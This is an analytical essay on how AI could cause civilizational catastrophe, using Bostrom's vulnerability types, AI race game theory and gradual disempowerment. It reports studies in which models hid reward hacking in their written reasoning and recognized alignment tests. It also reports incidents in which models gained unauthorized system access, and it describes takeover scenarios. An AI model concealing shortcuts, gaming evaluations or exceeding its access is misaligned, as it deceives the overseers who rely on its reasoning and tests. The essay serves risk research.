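Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. One common problem is the "reward hack", in which a model gets a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that merely returns the answers needed to pass a test.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning in one training run. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26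 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Anyone relying on the model's written reasoning would have thought that training was fixing the problem, when the problem was getting worse. This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any product. But *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect without any penalty on the content of the reasoning. A model trained with a common setting that discourages drifting too far from its original behavior learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

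Behavioral tests can also mislead developers. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the drop to the model becoming much better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

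A system might also behave well for genuine reasons in the situations its developers train and test it on, but badly elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of AI models at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Developers cannot test a system in every situation it will meet, and they have the least experience with situations where an AI system has great power.

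None of these models could have devastated civilization, and researchers discovered the problem in every case. The second limitation is unavoidable, because nobody can cite a flaw that everyone has missed. Still, the cases show that the evidence developers commonly rely on can look better while a model's behavior stays the same or gets worse. A developer could give a more capable system ordinary scrutiny, see good results, and still misjudge it.

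### Is the risk hidden if everyone is discussing it?

Bostrom's definition of Type-0 requires a hidden risk, but people, including developers' own employees, have been publicly describing the dangers of misaligned AI for years. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Nobody expected a collider to destroy the Earth, whereas many experts think there is a serious chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

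*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned of the danger, but NASA dismissed their concerns. The paper also argues that the objection that taking tiny probabilities of disaster seriously would forbid almost everything does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". If a disaster followed warnings like these, it would seem odd to attribute it to bad luck.

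The objection confuses knowing about the general risk from AI with knowing the flaws of a particular system. The designers of Castle Bravo knew that hydrogen bombs were extremely dangerous, but they did not know how lithium-7 would behave in theirs. An AI developer could likewise agree that misaligned AI might devastate civilization and still believe, after careful testing, that its own new system was aligned. Bostrom's criterion also covers actors who know about a risk but underestimate it, since it requires only that the harm be greater than they expected.

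This only partly answers the objection, because public knowledge of the general risk should affect how much testing a responsible developer does. Developers already know that models can recognize tests and that their written reasoning can be misleading. If developers could trust one another to wait, they would have little reason to deploy a very powerful system based on a few good test results. A true Type-0 disaster would require them to investigate these known problems, conclude that they had dealt with them, and still be wrong. This could easily happen, but it covers only some of the cases in which well-meaning people deploy misaligned AI.

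Some recent accidents fall outside it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident in August, although its testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The faulty setup was a surprise, but Anthropic had described both alignment problems in documents about earlier models, and people had not guarded against them well enough.

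The coordination test also depends on who counts as a key actor. Bostrom concedes that even the strangelet example is not a perfect one. The officials who fund colliders may care more than the public about scientific curiosity and less about small risks, and countries may compete for prestige. AI raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose all the leading developers agree that a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing devastation, but expect such enormous benefits that they would deploy it even without any rivalry. If only the developers count, the decision is not a coordination failure. But the rest of the world would bear most of the risk, and an agreement that included the public might well have prevented the deployment. If the public counts too, fewer AI disasters would be Type-0. The clearest cases would be those in which an informed public would also have approved the system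 because the evidence of its safety looked so good.

### What would prevent a Type-0 disaster?

Coordination alone would not prevent developers from deploying misaligned AI by mistake. If they all kept an agreement to rely on the same flawed tests, they would still deploy a misaligned system that passed them. The remedy is better knowledge, which lets people find the flaw or at least realize how little the tests show.

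One way to get it is to use several independent safety arguments, so that later ones protect against mistakes in earlier ones. Ord and colleagues give the example of a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. The study first argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays should already have produced equally dangerous ones. If that argument failed too, either the black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

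Suppose two ways of checking an AI system each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 per cent. But if they fail for the same reason, the chance may remain close to 10 per cent. For example, a model that recognizes when it is being tested could both behave well and write innocent-looking reasoning, so reading its reasoning might add little to testing its behaviour.

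Inspecting a model's internal activity could provide a more independent check, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey considers this increasingly urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

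Once researchers know about a flaw and can measure it, they can often reduce it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods significantly reduced the problems and outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public benchmarks so that they could score each correction objectively, and no benchmark exists for a flaw that nobody has thought of. They note that automated research could be dangerous where success is hard to judge, because errors might go undetected.

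Small failures can sometimes reveal such a flaw. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents that the same reasoning should predict. If a developer's safety argument implies that a system will take an unauthorized action once in a million tasks, and it does so once in a thousand, the argument is flawed. There would be no such warning with strangelets, since a single dangerous one would be enough to cause a catastrophe. AI systems often fail in small ways first, but the check would be much less useful for a system that behaved well until it had enough power to misbehave.

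Coordination can still help by giving researchers time. In Bostrom's story of the 1 per cent risk, an agreement to wait ten years would have let the scientists find out whether the atmosphere would ignite. If they had mistakenly calculated that there was no risk, nobody would have sought a delay. AI developers are in a better position than scientists who made that mistake, because they already have reasons to doubt their tests and could use a delay to improve them.

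## Can a race for dominance make deploying unverified AI the rational choice?

A developer who wants more time to test a system may be unable to take it, because a rival could use that time to get ahead. In a note to his paper, Bostrom gives this as a way a Type-2a vulnerability could arise in the real world. He writes that competition in a race to build superintelligence could force the leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone who will take greater risks. The harm would be an unintended risk externality.

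The prize in an AI race would be largest if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. A developer who thinks that much is at stake might accept a serious risk of catastrophe for a slightly better chance of winning.

### How competition lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this dilemma mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong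 one by taking fewer precautions.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation at the time, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

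Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, so that each has a 1/n chance of winning. One team now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

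At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

If two teams race with e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team wins half the time, and the winner's AI avoids disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. Cutting corners doesn't help either team win, because the other does the same. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5.

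The formula also shows why enmity and extra competitors make the race more dangerous. Greater enmity makes winning more valuable. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to avoid making its own AI more dangerous. The following table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to races with μ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
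|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. With enmity at e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. But when enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information, because a leader who can see that it is far ahead has no reason to cut its precautions.

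Extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, a larger field is more likely to contain a strong team that wins without taking risks. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

### Does fear of catastrophe slow the race?

In this model, all teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and can pick any level. Later models change these assumptions, and in some of them the race is no longer inevitable.

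Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that can only race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a win by racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If the winner takes everything, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, relative to the gap between losing and winning safely.

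For two evenly matched states with moderate uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds. Both states race if C is below about 0.8, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 2.2. Between those values, each state prefers to do what it expects the other to do, so both could end up racing or both could end up pausing. With less uncertainty, a small burst of speed is more likely to decide the race, and the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9.

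Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model could already represent a catastrophe much worse than defeat with low enmity, though Roussel and colleagues present this possibility as an addition. If the winner takes everything, C = 1 is equivalent to e = 0.5, and C = 9 to e = 0.1. Roussel and colleagues make a bigger change by having states choose between two policies instead of adjusting their safety gradually. In some situations, trust alone then decides the outcome. In another, a clear leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the state behind it races to catch up.

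*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on a competitor's decision to deploy. In its model, the catastrophe appears identically in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out when a competitor compares deploying with waiting. But it cancels out only if it is equally likely whatever the competitor does. If waiting would make it less likely, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait.

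Competitors can also watch one another and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

- If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint, because either would do better by racing.
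- If it is moderate, both racing and restraint are stable.
- If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples of moderate risk, both firms would be better off under mutual restraint, but a leader that slows down while its rival always races earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing. That loss is enough to keep the race going. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

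These results also qualify the 2013 finding that information about capabilities is dangerous. That finding applied to teams making a single decision, but the information helps firms that can punish a rival for abandoning restraint. If a firm can hide a new model inside the company, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. At moderate risk, restraint then holds only if that delay is short.

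Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for going too fast: each company bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to beat the others. His model follows three companies from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent.

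Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then worked out how strongly the companies must want to win to race that fast. The risk externality explains only a little of their speed. A company that bore a third of the danger and had no interest in beating anyone would accept a month's delay if that reduced the total hazard by 0.0075 (on a scale where small values are roughly probabilities). At racing speed, a month's delay would reduce it by 0.083, about 11 times as much, and the companies still don't slow down.

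Gan also calculates how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest to win. The share depends on which cause he removes first, but it averages 65 per cent across the two orders. It falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Making companies pay for the danger they impose on others would therefore leave much of the problem in place, because they would still want to win.

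### Launching to stop a worse rival

A developer might launch a dangerous system even if it cared only about safety. Suppose the leading developer has a system with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it waits, its rival will launch a system with a 30 per cent risk. If both finished their safety work first, the risk would be only 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but they fit the choice in Bostrom's note.

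If the leader is sure that the rival will go ahead, launching reduces the risk from 30 to 10 per cent. If it is unsure, let p be the probability that the rival would also wait. Waiting is then safer only if:

0.02 × p + 0.30 × (1 − p) < 0.10

Waiting is the leader's better choice only if p, the probability that its rival would also wait, is greater than about 0.71. A leader who puts that probability at 60 per cent should still launch, even though the result is five times as dangerous as if both had waited. By the coordination test this is a Type-2a vulnerability, because the leader would have waited if it could have relied on the rival to do the same.

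Launching makes sense in this example only if it prevents the rival's launch. If the rival launches anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 per cent, which is higher than if the leader had not launched. The argument for launching therefore depends on a decisive strategic advantage, or at least on the first system being powerful enough to stop or protect against the second. A leader who expects to gain only a few months of higher sales cannot justify launching on safety grounds.

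The leader also has to be right about who is more careful. Two developers might each believe that their own system carries a 10 per cent risk and the other's 30 per cent. They cannot both be right, but both would conclude that they had a duty to launch first. Developers know more about their own precautions than their rivals', and they have an obvious motive to think well of their own.

Trusting the rival to wait would not be enough to hold back a leader that also wanted to win. Suppose the leader cares a fifth as much about winning rather than losing as it does about avoiding a catastrophe, and that if both developers waited, each would be equally likely to win. Launching at once is then very slightly better for the leader than waiting, even if the rival is certain to wait. If winning matters more to the leader than that, it needs a reason to wait besides the rival's promise.

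### What would the winner win?

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, the attacker destroys its enemy and survives. A state that deployed a superintelligence it could not control would gain no such security, because the system would threaten that state as much as anyone else. A state that knew its system was misaligned would therefore have no reason to deploy it, and the incentive exists only because the state thinks the system may be aligned. This situation is closer to the Manhattan Project facing a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere than to a nuclear attack.

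A less capable model, even if misaligned, can write profitable software or help an army plan operations for years before its flaws cause serious damage. Developers can therefore have good commercial reasons to deploy systems with known defects, and the revenue from each system helps fund the next.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions usually used to justify a race also imply that racing is dangerous. The usual case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat another state's nuclear deterrent. A system that powerful would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. It could provide such an advantage only if its capabilities improved very suddenly, because rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene. Sudden improvement would leave researchers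 little time to develop new methods of control, and the race would draw resources away from that work.

They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to winning but would race if it expected the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. Their table, read in the way that fits their argument, gives a state 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine.

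The weak point is the payoff of 2. A government confident of controlling its superintelligence might value sole possession much more highly than peace with its rival. At a value of 12, it would race even if it was certain that the other state would hold back. Katzke and Futerman believe that war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy at home would probably spoil the victory. Their argument should persuade a government that shares this belief, but the governments most eager to race may not share it.

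Katzke and Futerman also describe a situation in which a state would race despite understanding the danger. In it, the United States believes that launching carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will develop superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider these two outcomes equally bad, they will launch. This resembles the example of the safety-minded leader, except that humanity survives in some of the futures that make up the 20 per cent. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the atmospheric ignition risk, saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

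Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect some officials to reason as the Americans do in that example. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". They call the result "global Russian roulette", and suggest that states could deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are also unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's project, and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research.

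Some people think the danger of misalignment is itself a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States room to slow down later and use some of that lead to work on alignment. This could work if the lead were large and the leader chose to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A close race would also leave the leader hardly any time to slow down.

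It is also uncertain whether the first superintelligence would bring dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. They also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public signs that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. But a state responds to what it believes about its rival, so if American leaders act as though China were racing, China may feel that it has to start.

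Deploying unverified AI might also be rational when the prize is much smaller than world domination. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't direct wars between great powers. A government or militia that was losing such a war might deploy a capable system before anyone had checked it properly, and might give it unusual authority because too few people were left to do the work. Kempkey and colleagues call this plausible but highly conditional. The combatants would first need access to AI capable enough to escape control, and safety measures would have to substantially reduce speed or performance. Even then, commanders might prefer a slower system that behaved predictably.

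### Has competition already reduced testing?

Some evidence suggests that competition has already shortened safety testing. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months. People familiar with the process linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can run more tests in less time, so a shorter schedule does not by itself mean that the testing was worse. But it leaves people less time to notice problems the automated tests were not designed to find.

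That month OpenAI also released a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, which allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Even with those conditions, the policy makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on those of its least careful competitor, much as in the 2013 model.

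Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. This is what one would expect in a Type-2a situation, where each competitor would welcome a slowdown but is unwilling to start one alone. Critics suggest that these leaders favor a slowdown because government restrictions would protect their companies from new competitors. They could have both motives, and we cannot tell from public statements which is stronger.

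*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants tended to stick with their early choices, and they also responded to their opponent's behavior and to the fear of falling behind. The results did not support the researchers' prediction about different levels of risk, or the idea that people who generally liked taking risks would be more likely to choose unsafe development. If developers behave the same way, replacing reckless executives with cautious ones might help less than expected, since cautious people also cut corners when they think they are losing. However, the participants were playing a simplified game in which an unsafe choice could not cause a real catastrophe.

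## Could misaligned AI do its damage through many small deployments, as pollution does?

In a race between developers, a single system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But developers also sell their systems to companies, government agencies and individuals, and each customer might hand over a little more work and authority to them than is safe. If no customer could do serious harm alone but all of them together could devastate civilization, the vulnerability would be Type-2b, which Bostrom illustrates with climate change.

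### A small gain for each user

Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario makes the climate more sensitive to emissions, and he suggests other changes that would also increase the danger. Fossil fuels could be cheaper and more plentiful, or clean energy harder to develop. Greenhouse gases could also build up for years with little visible effect before temperatures rose abruptly. In all these versions, each driver gets the whole benefit of a journey but bears only a tiny share of the harm.

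Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half the world into a ruinous action. He bases this on how little most people give to charity, but adds that people might give up more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good.

For a similar example with AI, using invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 firms, each worth $100 million. A firm can raise its value by 2 per cent, or $2 million, by letting AI agents make most of its decisions. The agents are slightly misaligned. Society can cope while fewer than 5,000 firms rely on them, but at 5,000 the economy collapses and every firm becomes worthless.

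One firm's choice causes the collapse only if exactly 4,999 others delegate. If the firm considers every number from 0 to 9,999 equally likely, the chance of this is one in 10,000. Its expected loss from delegating is $100 million ÷ 10,000, or $10,000. Its expected gain is about $1 million, because it gets the extra $2 million only if there is no collapse, which has a probability of about half. The gain is about 100 times the loss, so the firm delegates.

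The other firms would also lose everything in a collapse. Across all 10,000 firms, the expected loss from this one decision is about $100 million, 100 times what the firm expects to gain. Every firm faces the same choice, so they all delegate, and each loses $100 million for the sake of $2 million. Bostrom says that one actor's decision to be more careful would do "basically nothing" about a vulnerability of this type.

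A cautious majority of firms might not be enough to prevent the damage. Suppose all firms start at the same size and 60 per cent refuse to delegate to AI agents, but delegating makes the other 40 per cent grow 2 per cent a year faster. The delegating firms would produce more than half of total output after about 21 years, which matters if the danger depends on how much of the economy AI agents run rather than on how many firms use them.

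### Losing control without a takeover

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) gave an early and influential account of this route, though he said none of its concerns were new. He starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a company can measure profit more easily than the good it does its customers. AI would make everyone much better at pursuing measurable goals.

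For a while people could correct the results by choosing better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to make the corrections, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. Police systems might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and AI advisers might falsely convince investors that their money was changing the world. People really would be getting richer, so experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

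The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a sudden breakdown. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well, because doing a good job is a way to gain influence, and they would remain useful and apparently harmless for as long as that helped them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause a few automated systems to fail. This would expose other systems to unfamiliar conditions, and the failures would spread until people could not recover. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

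In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such a change. Once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have nobody else to do it, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop them from trying to reverse the change.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, pay for labor accounts for about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. AI could weaken this dependence in several steps:

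1. Companies that let AI systems make decisions outperform those that wait for human approval, so the cautious companies copy them or fail.
2. Human labor earns a shrinking share of income. People have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI and less from taxing workers. They then have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them, as happens in some states that live on oil.
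4. AI takes over police and military work. Rulers no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order, and they can stop protests before they grow.
5. Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favor of more automation, which speeds up all of these changes.

Fixing one part of the problem could make another part worse. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

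These steps do not all lead to devastation in Bostrom's sense. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than they are now but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the first case, GDP could rise quickly, so the outcome would not meet Bostrom's main threshold of mass death or a collapse in GDP. It might meet his stricter, existential threshold, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future. In the second case, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford food, which could also meet the main threshold.

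Gradual disempowerment also does not require misaligned AI because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, it can happen while each system does what its operator asks. An AI system that faithfully cuts a company's wage bill contributes to it as much as one that cheats. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a Type-2b danger of AI in general. Misalignment would make it worse, since people would be handing authority to systems that did not serve even the individuals and companies using them.

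### Would people let it happen?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes two objections. The first is that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This objection hardly applies to the danger from misaligned systems. The second is that people could deal with gradual problems as they appeared, whereas an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup might become apparent only when it was too late to respond.

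Gradual harm gives people time to respond, but perhaps not much. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that the slow stage would be unstable. In his view, people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage or, if they had lost the ability to do that, soon lose control almost completely. Christiano agreed that the slow stage could look brief to an onlooker, with a takeover following perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

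In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. People who lose their jobs or independence to a technology tend to resist it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for instance, protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly.

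This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly or happen everywhere at once, but it is weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need their workers, and AI would reduce that need, so resistance would probably have its best chance early. A country that protected its workers might also lose ground to one that did not. If protests led governments to agree on effective limits, that agreement would itself be a step out of the semi-anarchic default condition.

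### Failure through complexity

Manheim (2020), in *The fragile world hypothesis*, adds a fifth vulnerability to Bostrom's four. Even if none of the balls in the urn is black, white and gray ones could accumulate until civilization depends on so many connected systems that it collapses. Suppose a system needs all of its N parts to work, and each part i fails independently with probability F<sub>i</sub>. The chance that the system fails is:

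1 − (1 − F<sub>1</sub>)(1 − F<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − F<sub>N</sub>)

If each of 50 parts independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 40 per cent. A traditional family farm needed a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbors if something went wrong. A modern farm may need the same satellites, computer chips and remote servers as its neighbors, so they may be unable to help when one of these fails.

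Companies often do not know that their suppliers depend on the same source. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed one pigment factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint relied on it. Manheim cites research that found that 12 to 13 per cent of the direct suppliers of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms depended on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

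The incentives resemble those behind pollution. A company can lose at most what it has, however much damage its failure does to others, so it spends less on preventing failure than would be best for society. Moderate precautions may even add to the danger, because if failures become rare, people have time to build much more complicated systems before the next one. Christiano similarly worries that a society good at catching small AI failures might never get a medium-sized warning.

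Manheim's hypothesis depends on assumptions that he says could prove false. Engineers have already designed computer networks to survive the loss of individual machines, and future technologies might favor robustness over efficiency in other fields too. But his argument about shared suppliers applies easily to AI, because thousands of companies can use the same model.

Suppose each of the 10,000 firms in the earlier example has a 1 per cent chance each year that its AI agents will fail badly. If the failures are independent, about 100 firms will have one in a typical year, and the chance of 5,000 having one in the same year is practically zero. If all the firms use one model and the failures come from a flaw in it, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 10,000 will have one together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the shared model could plausibly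 bring down the whole economy.

Using several developers would help if their models had different flaws. With three developers each supplying a third of the firms, at least two of the models would have to fail before half the firms did. The chance of that is about 0.03 per cent a year if the flaws are independent, but they may not be. Manheim notes that Spectre, a set of security flaws in computer processors, affected every processor that used a certain common technique, whoever had made it. AI developers who train their models in similar ways could likewise produce similar flaws.

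### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Carbon dioxide comes from vehicles, farms, factories and power stations all over the world, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for every customer at once, which nobody can do with the exhaust from a billion cars.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are a closer comparison. Governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom cites as a success. Governments could restrict their manufacture instead of watching every refrigerator owner. Bostrom also imagines a world in which CFCs were far more useful to industry and caused severe, delayed warming. AI would be more like those imaginary CFCs, because demand for it is enormous and its producers would resist restrictions.

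The small number of producers also affects the classification. A developer whose model makes decisions for half the economy is a powerful actor. If it knows the model is unsafe but keeps selling it for fear of losing customers to a rival, the developer is in a Type-2a situation, even though each customer is in a Type-2b one. An agreement among the developers could then prevent harm that thousands of customers could not prevent by themselves.

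Control at the source has limits. Some developers, including DeepSeek in China, release their models' weights, after which anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that the developer cannot recall. Correcting misaligned models also would not stop well-behaved ones from replacing workers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a process in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live. It concludes that much of managing this risk would have to happen downstream, in how societies introduce AI and whether they meet people's basic needs.

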